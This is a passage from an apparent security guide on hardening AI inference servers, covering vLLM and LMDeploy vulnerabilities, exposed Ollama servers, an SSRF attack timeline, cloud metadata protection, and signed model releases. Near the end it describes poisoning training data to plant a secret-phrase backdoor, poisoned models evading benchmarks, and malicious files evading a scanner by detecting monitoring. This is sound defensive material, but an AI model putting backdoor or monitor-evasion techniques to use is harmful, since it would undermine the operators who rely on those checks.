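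Code that handles sparse tensors has needed repeated repairs. An early fix turned off the feature that accepted these tensors but did not add the missing check, so anyone who turned the feature back on was still unprotected, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026). GitLab describes a later repair that attackers could bypass by sending two tensors in one request. The check depended on a setting shared by the whole process, and the server could switch that setting off after finishing with one tensor but before loading the other.

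### One request, thousands of replies

A small, valid request can also require an enormous amount of work. In vLLM, the parameter `n` sets how many independent replies the model writes to the same prompt. Versions before 0.19.0 had no upper limit on `n`. The server copied the request for each reply before any copy reached the scheduler, so a single request with a huge `n` could exhaust the server's memory, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34756 Detail*. vLLM now rejects values above 16,384 by default, and the project suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services.

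Suppose each reply can be up to 500 tokens long and a server generates a total of 2,000 tokens per second across all customers. The company's model needs 327,680 bytes of KV cache per token.

| Value of `n` | Tokens generated | Server time | Cache if all replies ran at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.25 seconds | 0.16 GB |
| 64 | 32,000 | 16 seconds | 10 GB |
| 128 | 64,000 | 32 seconds | 21 GB |
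| 16,384 | 8,192,000 | 68 minutes | 2,684 GB |

A server could not hold 2,684 GB of cache, so it would generate the replies in groups while other customers waited. The default ceiling prevents the crash but still lets one caller occupy a server for more than an hour. The assistant shows customers one reply at a time, so its application code should always set `n` to 1.

A request can also stay within the limit on each field and still generate a large number of replies, because the values multiply. One of vLLM's paths accepts a list of prompts, and GitLab reports that the server placed no limit on the list's length. A hundred prompts with `n` at 128 would produce 12,800 replies. An operator who offers this path should cap the total number of tokens a request could generate.

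Quotas should count tokens, because a quota of 100 requests per hour counts a request for one reply the same as a request for 128. The gateway can reserve the largest number of tokens a request might use, then return the unused tokens to the quota when the reply ends. For an 8,000-token conversation with one reply of up to 500 tokens, it would reserve 8,500.

### How many model servers are exposed

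Reports on exposed AI systems often cite a count of 320,102 reachable services from *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, by Hou, Han and colleagues (2025). They searched FOFA, a commercial index of internet-connected machines, for the page titles, headers and port numbers typical of 15 software packages. The count dates from April 20, 2025, and covers more than model servers, since the packages include chat interfaces and Jupyter, a general programming notebook.

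The researchers then sent requests without credentials to random samples from 13 of the packages, sized for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The results varied widely.

| Package | Use | Services in the index | Sample | Responded without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Model server | 155,423 | 384 | 80.47% |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | 37,242 | 381 | 0.52% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Programming | 24,531 | 379 | 13.98% |
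| Gradio | Model demonstrations | 9,729 | 370 | 16.22% |
| vLLM | Model server | 6,077 | 362 | 2.76% |
| llama.cpp | Model server | 4,234 | 353 | 10.20% |

Applying each rate to its package's total gives about 133,000 open services, 94% of them running Ollama, so the study mostly measures one product. The low rate for vLLM is weak evidence that its operators are careful, because a service may fail to respond for reasons other than access control. The researchers also found that about 130,000 of the 320,102 services used unencrypted connections.

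In the later study *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found far fewer Ollama servers. They scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses every day for a year and counted between 10,473 and 16,821 servers a day that gave a valid Ollama response. The peak came on April 25, 2025, five days after Hou and colleagues had counted more than nine times as many.

Out-of-date index entries can't easily explain the difference, since four fifths of the sampled Ollama services responded. Repeated entries may explain part of it. Hou and colleagues found that 6,206 services listed under one domain name shared two addresses, whereas Xu and colleagues counted each address once. The daily scan is the better source for the number of machines open on a given day, though it ran from a single location and missed servers on other ports.

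Xu and colleagues also describe how servers end up exposed. Ollama has no built-in authentication. Installed directly, it accepts connections only from its own machine, but the standard command for running it in Docker, a tool for packaging software, opens it to every network the machine is on. About a quarter of the 152,137 addresses seen over the year appeared on only one day, and a tenth appeared on 90 days or more. Owners rarely updated vulnerable servers. For five known flaws, at most 2.9% of the vulnerable addresses had moved to a fixed version by the end of the study. The support assistant's company is more likely to be exposed through an engineer's forgotten test server than through its main service.

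### What strangers send

In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) built a honeypot, a decoy with no legitimate users. It imitated 14 AI services, including Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, but sent prewritten replies and never ran a model or any code it received. The first probes arrived within hours. Over eight weeks from May to July 2026, the decoy received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most were reconnaissance, since 71% of the addresses sent only one request and 64% of all requests asked for the front page or a list of models.

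Three addresses sent more dangerous requests, 601 in total, to the imitation of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's function for testing the connection to an outside tool starts whatever program the caller names. Each request named Python and supplied code that would have searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and AI provider keys. On a real gateway, the reply would have contained whatever the code found, disguised as a tool description. Blocking outbound connections would not have stopped this theft, because the data would have left over the connection the attacker had opened.

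The attackers tried 14 versions of the path, some with double slashes. A rule that blocks one version can miss another, but an allowlist blocks every version that isn't on it.

Hammouchi and Lenzini present the deployment as a test of their tool and draw no conclusions about attacks in general. They ran one server, and three addresses are too few to show how common the theft attempts are. Nobody used the fake credentials they planted. They attribute this partly to not having spread the credentials where thieves look.

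### Requesting every path from outside

Engineers can test the allowlist by requesting every path the inference server exposes. They should take the list of paths from the running server, because plugins and settings can add paths that the manual doesn't mention. vLLM keeps this list in `app.routes`. They then add the gateway's own management paths and run the test against a copy of the service with the same configuration, because a successful call to `/pause` or `/update_weights` would disrupt the live service.

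A machine on the internet requests each path through the gateway, once without credentials and once with an ordinary customer's login. It tries every common method, such as GET, POST and DELETE. It then repeats the requests with double slashes, with encoded letters, and with a slash or question mark in the Host header. Many web tools silently change such requests to correct them, so the engineers need one that sends exactly what they type.

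Only a POST request to `/chat` with a valid login should succeed. The engineers check the inference server's log to confirm that no other requests reached it, because a "not found" reply could have come from either the gateway or the inference server. They also send an otherwise valid request with an extra field `n`, and a small PNG file that declares 200 million pixels, and confirm that the gateway rejects both.

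The same machine should try the ports that model servers commonly use, including 8000 and 11434, on every public address the company rents. This can reveal test servers that bypass the gateway. The engineers should repeat the whole test after each server upgrade, because a new version may add paths.

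## Confining the inference server

Sooner or later the gateway will pass a hostile request, because its software has a flaw or because an engineer loosened a rule. The damage then depends on what the inference server can reach. In the support assistant, it can reach the destinations in the connection table and three others that the table omits, because traffic to them never crosses the edge of a zone:

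- other programs on the same machine, through the loopback address 127.0.0.1
- the cloud provider's metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which gives each rented machine its settings and the credentials for its workload identity
- the provider's DNS resolver, which looks up names and forwards unfamiliar ones to servers on the internet

### The LMDeploy attack

LMDeploy is an open-source inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory. A chat request can include a picture's web address in a field called `image_url`, and the server downloads the picture. Versions before 0.12.3 checked only that the address began with `http`, so an attacker could make the server fetch an internal address that the attacker couldn't reach directly. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The model's safety training can't prevent it, because the server fetches the address before it runs the model.

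Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the flaw, CVE-2026-33626. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the advisory. According to the entry, LMDeploy listened on every network interface and required no API key by default.

GitHub published the advisory on its main page at 15:04 UTC on April 21, 2026. The first attempt on a honeypot run by the security company Sysdig came 12 hours and 31 minutes later, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). Sysdig found no public exploit code, but the attacker hardly needed any because the advisory names the vulnerable file and the missing check, and OSV's copy includes a sample request. The attacker's first request used the same model name and target address as that sample.

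The 12-hour figure comes from one attacker and one company's decoys. LMDeploy's developers had posted the advisory in their repository on April 18, so anyone watching it had about three and a half days' warning. A company that patches once a month would have been too late in either case.

The attacker sent ten requests in eight and a half minutes.

| Time (UTC) | Request | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
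| 03:35:22 | Image from the metadata service's credentials path | Steal cloud credentials |
| 03:37:45 | Image from 127.0.0.1, port 6379 | Find Redis, a database often used for caching |
| 03:41:07 | Image from a one-time name at a public callback service | Learn whether the server can reach the internet |
| Before 03:42 | `/` | Identify the server |
| Before 03:42 | `/openapi.json` | List the server's paths |
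| Before 03:42 | Chat message without an image, to a second model | See whether that model responds |
| 03:42:35 | `/distserve/p2p_drop_connect` | Test a control path that disconnects model servers from each other |
| 03:43:17 | Image from 127.0.0.1, port 8080 | Find an administration page |
| 03:43:36 | Image from 127.0.0.1, port 3306 | Find a MySQL database |
| 03:43:53 | Image from 127.0.0.1, port 80 | Find a web server |

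The attacker stole nothing, because the target was a decoy. On a real server, the first request would have returned only the name of the machine's role, and the attacker would have needed a second request using that name to get the credentials. The credentials would also have had to come back through a function that expects an image. The advisory lists credential theft as a result of the flaw, but its published test shows only that LMDeploy contacted the researcher's listener.

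Scanning for databases is easier because an error message alone can show that a port is open. The request to `/distserve/p2p_drop_connect` had an empty body and specified no server, so it probably tested only whether the path responded.

### What each defense would have stopped

Four of the ten requests went directly to LMDeploy's paths. A path allowlist at the gateway would have blocked all of them except the ordinary chat message. The other six used the image loader, and the table shows how each defense alone would have affected them.

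| Defense | Metadata service | Four ports on the server itself | Outside callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address validation | Stops it | Stops them | No effect |
| Media-domain allowlist | Stops it | Stops them | Stops it |
| Refusing redirects | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Session tokens for metadata | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow workload identity | Limits what stolen credentials can do | No effect | No effect |
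| Default-deny outbound rules | No effect on AWS | No effect | Stops the connection, but not the DNS lookup |

### Checking image addresses

With address validation, the server looks up the host name and refuses private, loopback and metadata addresses. LMDeploy added such a check in version 0.12.3. The callback service has an ordinary public address, so the check would not have blocked that request.

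These checks are easy to get wrong. The code suggested in the LMDeploy advisory looks up a name, checks the resulting address, and then gives the name to the downloader, which looks it up again. An attacker who runs the DNS server for that name can answer the first lookup with a harmless address and the second with 169.254.169.254. The suggested code also checks only IPv4 addresses, although the downloader may use IPv6. A safer loader looks up the name once, checks every address returned, and connects to an address it has checked.

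Redirects are another way around the check. OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026) reports that LMDeploy, through version 0.14.0, validated only the address in the request, so an attacker could supply the address of their own website and have it redirect the server to the metadata service. None of the April requests used a redirect. Still, an address check gives little protection if the server follows redirects without checking each new address.

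vLLM had the same kind of flaw as LMDeploy. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) points to a media-domain allowlist as the fix. The operator lists the sites that images may come from in `--allowed-media-domains`, and vLLM refuses the rest. Unless the operator sets this list, callers can name any site. vLLM also advises setting `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS` to 0, so that a permitted site can't redirect the server elsewhere.

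Attackers could bypass the allowlist in two later versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) explains that vLLM used one library to check an address and another to download from it, and the two interpreted backslashes differently. The developers changed the checking library, but one download function used a third library that parsed some addresses differently from the new one, according to OSV's *GHSA-v359-jj2v-j536* (2026). The checker read `allowed.example\@evil.example` as the site `allowed.example` followed by a path, while the downloader treated everything before the `@` as a user name and connected to `evil.example`. Version 0.17.0 fixed this.

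The support assistant can avoid the problem by having its application code put the photograph's bytes in the request, so the inference servers never need to download a picture. The proxy on each inference server can then refuse any `image_url` that begins with `http`. The company should also set vLLM's allowlist to a domain it owns that hosts nothing, in case someone misconfigures the proxy.

### Protecting the metadata service

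In the original version of AWS's metadata service, any program on a machine could get the machine's credentials with a GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page or an image loader sends to fetch an image. In 2019 AWS added a second version, IMDSv2, which requires a session token. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes the token exchange.

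1. The program sends a PUT request, a type normally used for uploads, and asks for a token.
2. The service returns a secret token that is valid for up to six hours.
3. The program includes the token in a header with every later request.

LMDeploy's image loader could send only GET requests and couldn't add the header, so the first request in the April attack would have failed. Sysdig considers this requirement the most cost-effective control for this type of flaw.

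The company has to require tokens, because a machine that accepts both versions of the metadata service is as exposed as before. According to AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*, changing an account's default doesn't affect existing machines, so engineers must change those individually. As a second check, a storage bucket's policy can refuse credentials issued by the old version, because credentials carry a label that shows which version issued them.

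IMDSv2 also has a hop limit, which controls how far the reply containing the token can travel. Each device that forwards a network packet subtracts 1 from a counter in the packet and discards the packet if the counter reaches 0. With a limit of 1, the reply can reach a program on the machine but can't pass through the machine to another network. Some containers, which are isolated packages of software that share one operating system, sit on a separate network inside the machine, so the reply doesn't reach them.

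AWS recommends a hop limit of 2 for machines that run containers, so that the containers can get credentials from the metadata service. Sysdig recommends a limit of 1, which is meant to keep containers from reaching the service. Many machines start with a limit of 2, so the company has to change it to 1 itself.

Even then, the limit works only for some containers. Latacora, a security consultancy, tested it on Amazon's container service, ECS, in *ECS on EC2* (2025).

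| Network mode | Container's connection | Can reach metadata with a limit of 1 | What blocks access |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bridge` | Private network inside the machine | No | The limit itself |
| `awsvpc` | Its own network interface | Yes | Setting `ECS_AWSVPC_BLOCK_IMDS` to true |
| `host` | The machine's interface | Yes | A setting that also takes away the container's own identity |

Latacora also notes that AWS's firewall rules, whether applied to a machine or a subnet, can't block the metadata service. A container in host mode therefore needs a firewall running on the machine itself.

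Session tokens give no protection once an intruder can run code on the server, because that code can request a token like any other program. The credential-stealing program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured on their decoy did this, and tried the old version of the metadata service if the new one failed. It also computed the service's address while running, so a search of its code for "169.254.169.254" would have found nothing.

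A firewall in the machine's operating system can block such a program. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran all their decoy's services as a single user and had the kernel drop every new outbound connection from that user, except to the machine itself. The company can adapt this by loading the weights and serving the model as different users. A small loader program obtains credentials, copies the weights to local disk and exits. vLLM runs as the other user, which the kernel blocks from reaching the metadata service. An intruder who takes over vLLM then has the weights but can't get credentials from the metadata service, unless they also gain administrator rights and remove the rule.

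The firewall rule has to match the container's network mode. The decoy's container used host mode, so the machine's ordinary outbound rules applied to its traffic. Traffic from a bridge-mode container takes a different path and needs a rule in Docker's own firewall chain.

### Narrow identities and outbound rules

A narrow workload identity limits what an attacker can do with stolen credentials, though it would not have blocked any of the ten requests. According to Sysdig, image-capable model servers typically have broad permissions that cover model files, training data and sometimes other cloud accounts. The assistant's inference identity can only read the current weights.

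Default-deny outbound rules would have blocked only the callback request, because loopback traffic never passes through a network firewall and AWS's firewall rules don't apply to the metadata service. Outbound rules matter more after a break-in, when an intruder wants to download tools or send data out.

Security groups also don't filter DNS queries to Amazon's resolver, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*. Even if a firewall had blocked the connection to the callback service, the resolver would have forwarded the lookup, and the attacker would have seen it arrive. An intruder can also send out stolen data in the names they look up. AWS sells a separate DNS firewall, and an inference server needs so few names that the company can put them all on an allowlist.

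The following outbound rules would suit the assistant's inference servers.

| Destination | Permitted use | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote cache | Cache ports only | Security group |
| Release storage | Reading the current weights | Private endpoint and its policy |
| Logs | Adding records | Security group and the log service |
| Administration zone | Renewing credentials, fetching approved software | Security group and the two services |
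| DNS resolver | Listed names only | DNS firewall |
| Metadata service | Programs that need credentials, but not vLLM | Firewall on the machine |
| Other programs on the machine | Listed ports only | Firewall on the machine, plus logins on each program |
| Everything else | None | Security group |

Sysdig recommends an alert whenever an inference program contacts a metadata, private or loopback address, and says such connections should never occur in normal operation. This rule is too strict for the assistant, whose servers use private addresses to reach the remote cache. The company should instead alert on any destination not on the list.

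Outbound rules also can't easily distinguish forged requests from vLLM's legitimate ones, because both come from the same program. OSV describes this problem for llm-d, a system that runs vLLM across a cluster. An attacker could forge a request that reports false cache usage to the cluster's manager, which might then add or shut down servers unnecessarily. The manager therefore needs to authenticate the sender of those reports.

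### Why allowing all of S3 is too much

The inference servers need access to S3, Amazon's object storage, to load the weights. A firewall rule that allows connections to S3's published address ranges also allows connections to every other AWS customer's buckets, because they share those addresses. An intruder can use credentials for their own AWS account to upload the weights to their own bucket. The company's storage policies don't prevent this, because the request uses neither the company's identity nor the company's bucket.

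The intruder can also use the company's identity to upload data to an outside bucket. AWS describes how someone could create a bucket in a personal account with a policy that accepts a company's credentials. A narrow server identity blocks this method because it has no permission to upload anything.

To block both, the company attaches a policy to the private endpoint the servers use to reach S3. The default policy allows full access to every bucket, according to AWS's *Gateway endpoints for Amazon S3*. The company can replace it with one that allows only the company's own identities, and allows them only to read objects under the current-weights prefix in the release bucket. Uploads to any other bucket then fail, no matter whose credentials the intruder uses. If an AWS service on the machine downloads drivers or agents from an Amazon-owned bucket, the policy must also allow reads from that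 bucket.

Some details can undo the policy:

- The endpoint policy covers only requests that pass through the endpoint. If the subnet also has a route to the internet, an intruder can reach S3's public address instead.
- A rule that requires only that the caller and the bucket belong to the same organization lets an attacker through, because the attacker's account and bucket do belong together. AWS's *Perimeter overview* therefore tells customers to write their own organization's identifier into the rule.
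- Permission for every S3 action includes changes to a bucket's replication and inventory settings. AWS's *Preventing data exfiltration in a private VPC* warns that these could send file names to another account.

Other clouds have similar controls. Google Cloud lets customers draw a service perimeter, which by default blocks access to its services across the boundary.

Data can leak past even a correct policy if the provider's own systems have a flaw. *Breaching the data perimeter*, by the security company Tracebit, describes one in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. When an endpoint policy refused a request to an attacker's table, AWS still recorded the attempt in the attacker's audit log. The attacker could hide up to 1 KB of data in each request, in the field that identifies the caller's software. Sending out the assistant's weights this way would have taken about 140 million requests,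 but a stolen password would have fit in one. S3 didn't have this flaw, and AWS fixed it in DynamoDB in September 2024.

### Traffic between model servers

vLLM exchanges data between the processors that share a model through PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose channels are unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. A model that fits on one machine still has this problem. vLLM warns that PyTorch may open a coordination service called TCPStore even then, and that by default it listens on every network interface. An operator who checks only port 8000 would miss it.

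OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) describes a vulnerability in PyNcclPipe, one of vLLM's methods for moving KV cache between machines. PyNcclPipe sent control messages in pickle, a Python format for storing objects. A pickle message can specify a function for the receiver to run while it rebuilds the object. vLLM didn't check who had sent a message, so an attacker who could connect to the service could join as another model server and send one that ran a system command.

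This service listened on all interfaces even when operators tried to restrict it to a private address with the `--kv-ip` option, because PyTorch used that address only for outgoing connections. PyTorch's developers said this behavior was intentional, so vLLM added a workaround in version 0.8.5. The flaw affected only deployments that used PyNcclPipe with vLLM's older engine. The workaround restricts where the service listens but doesn't make pickle safe, so a hostile machine on the private network could still attack the service.

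A second flaw, described in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202*, exposed data instead of running code. When a model was spread over several machines, vLLM broadcast internal messages through a socket that also listened on all network interfaces. Anyone who could connect to it could read them. Red Hat rates the loss of confidentiality as serious because the messages could reveal customers' queries. The US National Vulnerability Database records no loss of confidentiality but a serious loss of availability. Under both assessments, an attacker needed network access but no credentials.

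The company should therefore put traffic between its model servers on a separate network that the gateway and other zones can't reach. It should set `VLLM_HOST_IP` and `--kv-ip` to addresses on that network. It should still use a firewall, since the software may ignore these settings. If the company must encrypt this traffic, it has to do so outside vLLM, for example with IPsec, which encrypts packets between machines.

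This network keeps outsiders away from the model servers, but an intruder on one server could still use the internal channels to attack the others. Each group of machines that shares a copy of the model should accept internal connections only from its own members. The assistant's model fits on one large machine with several processors, so the company can block all network access to PyTorch's ports and open only the ports for the remote cache.

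### Ray clusters and ShadowRay

Models too large for one machine often run on Ray, a framework for distributing Python programs across a cluster. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can execute any code on any of its machines. vLLM therefore treats the whole cluster as one trust domain and doesn't try to protect the driver, its coordinating program, from the workers that run the model.

With its newer Ray executor, vLLM copies the driver's environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts) to every worker on other machines. It leaves out only a few worker-specific settings and the names on a blocklist, so a new credential that an operator gives only to the driver spreads to those workers by default. On Linux, a program can often read the environment of other programs that run as the same user. The credential stealer that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured searched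 there first, looking for about 80 well-known variable names.

It is safer to keep secrets out of the environment and have the driver read them from a protected file or a secrets manager than to add them to vLLM's blocklist, because operators might forget one. Training and serving should never share a Ray cluster, because a compromised training library could then run code on the machines that serve customers.

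Ray's dashboard, a web interface for managing a cluster, has no login by design. Its developers assumed that operators would put a firewall around the cluster. In the ShadowRay campaign, which Oligo Security reported in 2024, attackers found clusters without a firewall and used Ray's interface to run their code, steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Hammouchi and Lenzini see the campaign as a predictable result of software that leaves isolation to the operator. The vLLM project recommends running Ray on an isolated network, with encrypted connections open only to authorized machines.

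### Containers are a weak boundary

Operators often run an inference server in a container. Containers on one machine share its operating system, so AWS tells ECS customers not to treat them as a security boundary. In the ECScape attack, for example, a container with few permissions gets the machine's credentials from the metadata service and uses them to impersonate the ECS agent, the program that manages containers on that machine. AWS then sends the attacking container the credentials of every other container there.

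Flaws in graphics-processor software can also let an attacker escape a container. In 2025, NVIDIA disclosed two in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to its processors. CVE-2025-23359 let a specially made container image reach the host machine's files, and CVE-2025-23266 let one run code with elevated permissions. Version 1.17.8 fixes both. The attacker has to get a malicious image started, so the main risk is to services that run customers' containers.

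The assistant runs only images from the company's approved store. The company should still give each inference server its own virtual machine and run no container there whose identity has more permissions than the server's. An intruder who escapes the container can then reach little more than the inference server already could. Sandboxes for model-written code need a separate machine for the same reason.

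### Tests from inside the server

Engineers should start a copy of the inference container with the same user, network mode and identity as the live one, and run the following tests from a command line inside it.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Request metadata without a token | Refusal or no reply |
| Request a metadata token, over IPv4 and IPv6 | No token |
| Connect to a company test site outside the network, by name and by address | No connection |
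| Look up a new name in a domain whose DNS server the company runs | No query in that server's log |
| Upload a harmless file to a bucket in a separate test account, with that account's credentials | Refusal |
| Upload it again with the server's identity, to a test bucket that accepts that identity | Refusal |
| Search the environment of every readable program for credentials | None found |

The engineers should first confirm that both uploads succeed from a machine outside the company's network, using an identity that has permission to upload. Otherwise, a mistake in the test bucket's settings could block the uploads and make the endpoint policy appear to work.

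To test the image loader, the engineers send chat requests to vLLM, bypassing the proxy. The image addresses should include a test listener on 127.0.0.1, the outside test site, a page that redirects to the listener, and an address containing a backslash and an `@`. The engineers then check the logs of the listener and the test site. An error from vLLM doesn't prove that the address was blocked, because the server may have fetched it before rejecting the content.

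Finally, they list every port the machine is listening on and the program that opened it. They then try to connect to each port from the gateway's zone and from another inference server. The gateway should reach only port 8000, and other inference servers should reach only the cache ports. They should list the ports again while the model is answering requests, because PyTorch may open its ports only when the model starts.

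## Separating training from serving and moving models between them

Confining an inference server makes its weights harder to steal, but doesn't help if someone tampered with those weights before the server loaded them. The company also has to control how new models move from the training machines to the inference servers, and who can influence the training data.

### What training and serving need

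A retraining job reads many conversations, runs for hours or days, and keeps writing checkpoints, which are snapshots that let it resume after a crash. In a common setup, training software stores 12 bytes of working values per parameter in addition to the 2-byte weight, so a checkpoint of the support assistant's model takes about 980 GB. An inference server reads the finished 140 GB model when it starts and writes no model files.

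If the programs shared an identity, an intruder on an inference server could copy the training archive and replace the model. In the table, each program therefore has only the storage permissions it needs.

| Identity | Training data | Candidate models | Current weights | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export job | Add | None | None | None |
| Retraining job | Read | Add | Read | None |
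| Evaluation job | None | Read | Read | None |
| Release program | None | Read | Add and remove | Read and add |
| Inference server | None | None | Read | None |

"Add" means creating new files without overwriting old ones. In object storage, a program that can create files can normally also overwrite them, so the company has to use versioning or write-once storage to protect existing files. None of these programs can delete an earlier version, so an intruder who controls one can't destroy the copies the company would need for recovery.

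The evaluation job tests candidate models on its own machine in the training zone, and the company has to add the job's access to the connection table. The retraining job keeps its checkpoints on disks in the training zone and copies only the finished weights to release storage.

In publishing open-source models on GitHub, Microsoft's AI researchers included a download link that contained an Azure storage token. The token gave access to the whole storage account instead of just the models' folder. The security company Wiz, which reported the leak in 2023, found 38 TB of private files there, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. The token, which the researchers had set to expire in 2051, also allowed writing and deleting, so a stranger could have replaced the published models with malicious files. A read-only token for the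 models' folder would have exposed only what the researchers meant to publish.

### From checkpoint to live model

A new version of the assistant's model goes through seven steps.

1. **Convert.** The retraining job takes the weights out of its last checkpoint, saves them in a format that can't contain code, and puts them in a new candidate folder with the tokenizer and configuration files.
2. **Scan.** The evaluation job rejects unexpected file types and checks the rest for malicious code before any program loads them.
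3. **Evaluate.** It runs the candidate without internet access and compares its answers with the current model's. NSA and its partners recommend a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before every update.
4. **Sign.** The release program computes a cryptographic digest of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. It lists the digests in a manifest, waits for two engineers to approve it, and signs it with a private key.
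5. **Publish.** The release program copies the files to the current-weights folder, under a name that contains the manifest's digest, and keeps a second copy among the earlier versions.
6. **Load.** The deployment tools give each inference server the digest of the approved manifest. The server's loader program checks the manifest against that digest, verifies the signature, and compares every file with the manifest before vLLM opens any of them.
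7. **Roll back.** If the new model misbehaves, the release program restores an earlier version and the deployment tools send out its digest.

The evaluation report has to list the digests of the files it covers, and the release program has to refuse any file whose digest isn't listed. Otherwise malicious code in the training zone could submit a harmless model for evaluation and swap in another before the release program signs it.

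Servers should load models by digest because anyone who can redirect a name such as "latest" can change which model customers get. If servers checked only signatures, an intruder could put an older version with a known fault back into service, because its signature would still be valid. A digest check would reject that version because its digest wouldn't match the one in the server's configuration. Checking digests takes little time. At 1 GB per second, a loader can check the assistant's weights in 140 seconds, or less if it checks several files at once.

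NSA and its partners advise storing the digests in a vault apart from the model files, so that someone who alters the files can't alter the digests to match. Engineers can test that the loader refuses a copy of the model with one changed byte, a manifest signed with the wrong key, and an old but correctly signed version.

Rolling back a model takes more than restoring its files. Engineers must empty the remote KV cache whenever they change models, because results computed with one set of weights are wrong for another. They also have to choose a version without the fault. Each retraining starts from the current weights, so a fault that the model learned in March may be in every version since. They should also keep customers' conversations with the faulty model out of the next training set.

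### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves only that someone with the signing key signed exactly these bytes. An unauthorized person could have held the key, the evaluation could have covered the wrong questions, or the training data could have been contaminated.

Suppose a group of customers stages conversations that teach the model to approve any refund when a message contains an odd phrase. The retraining job produces poisoned weights, which pass evaluation because nobody thinks to test the phrase, and two engineers approve the release. The release program then signs the poisoned model, and the signature passes verification on every inference server.

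General benchmarks are unlikely to catch this. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on data that included up to 1% poisoned examples. On three standard benchmarks, the poisoned models' scores differed from the originals' by 1 percentage point on average and never by more than 3.4. Ordinary retraining could easily cause such a difference. The company should add its own tests, such as several hundred questions about refund policy, and review every answer that changed between versions. These tests can find a false claim that the model repeats to everyone, but they will probably miss behavior that depends on a secret phrase.

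Signatures are more useful for tracing a fault after someone discovers it. If each manifest also lists the training batches and the code version, engineers can find every release trained on a bad batch. For data, the May 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies similarly recommends signing dataset updates and recording every change in an append-only ledger. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the agencies say to abort the run and audit the whole database.

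### Why opening a model file can run code

PyTorch's traditional model files (usually `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`) use pickle, the same format that made vLLM's cache-transfer service vulnerable. Because pickle data can specify functions to run, an attacker can hide a command in what looks like a file of weights. The command runs as soon as someone loads the file.

The safetensors format removes this possibility. A safetensors file contains a header, which gives the name, number type and dimensions of each array, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and does not execute any code from the file.

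However, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that weights-only files shift trust to the accompanying custom layers, preprocessing steps, software libraries and code that defines the model's structure. The support assistant's configuration, for example, includes a template that arranges each conversation before it reaches the model. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction to every prompt without changing the weights. The manifest should therefore cover every file in the release, and the inference servers should take model code only from the company's approved software store.

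A format designed to be safe can also have flaws. Keras, another machine-learning framework, has a safe mode that is meant to stop model files from running code. In early 2025, researchers disclosed CVE-2025-1550, a flaw that let a malicious file run code even in safe mode by misusing the way Keras looks up a model's components. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, added detection rules for the flaw. Digregorio and colleagues report that other scanners on the site still failed to detect such files weeks later.

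### Scanning model files

Malicious files have appeared on Hugging Face for years. In 2024, the MalHug scanner checked more than 705,000 models from the site and found 91 malicious ones, or about 1 in 7,700. It looked for suspicious code patterns, so it could have missed files that used unfamiliar methods.

Digregorio and colleagues instead run the model and watch what it does to the computer, an approach they call MOAT. Loading a model normally involves only a few kinds of action, such as reading the model file and reserving memory. MOAT keeps an allowlist of these actions for each framework and phase of use, and treats any other action, such as starting another program or connecting to a server, as suspicious.

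Their working version, RE-MOAT, intercepts the requests a program makes to the Linux kernel and translates each into an action with its context, so reading `model.pt` and reading the system's password file count as different actions. To build the allowlists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checked each new kind of action by hand. Each list has 4 to 21 entries. They estimate that an experienced analyst could add another framework in one or two working days.

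RE-MOAT detected all 31 sample attacks in the first experiment, which used eight published flaws, one that was not yet public, and an earlier attack technique. The researchers then ran it on 77,974 files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and they confirmed by manual inspection that all 23 were malicious. They inspected only the flagged files, so this experiment shows that false alarms are rare but not how many malicious files the tool missed.

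A third experiment compared several tools on 334 files that earlier researchers had labeled as malicious or harmless. Digregorio and colleagues changed 21 labels from malicious to harmless, mostly for files that ran a command but only printed a message, so the results depend on which labels one accepts.

| Tool | Missed, new labels | False alarms, new labels | Missed, original labels | False alarms, original labels |
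|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0% | 0% | 26.2% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 8.5% | 12.7% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | 28.8% | 0.4% | 47.5% | 0.4% |
| PickleBall | 0% | 26.5% | 0% | 20.5% |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 0% | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% |

The new labels make sense for judging harm, since printing a message does no damage. A company that publishes its own model can be stricter and refuse any file that runs code. PyTorch's weights-only mode caught every malicious file under either set of labels. Its many false alarms would annoy people who download models from strangers, but the company controls how its own files are made and can save them in a form the mode accepts. RE-MOAT would be more useful if the company imported an outside model.

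RE-MOAT has no protection against a file whose code detects the monitoring and delays its malicious actions until the monitoring ends. The Hugging Face experiment covered only loading and skipped files larger than 16 GiB and those that needed extra libraries. The tool also can't detect poisoned weights, because a model that gives bad answers makes the same system calls as one that gives good answers.

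### Compiled caches

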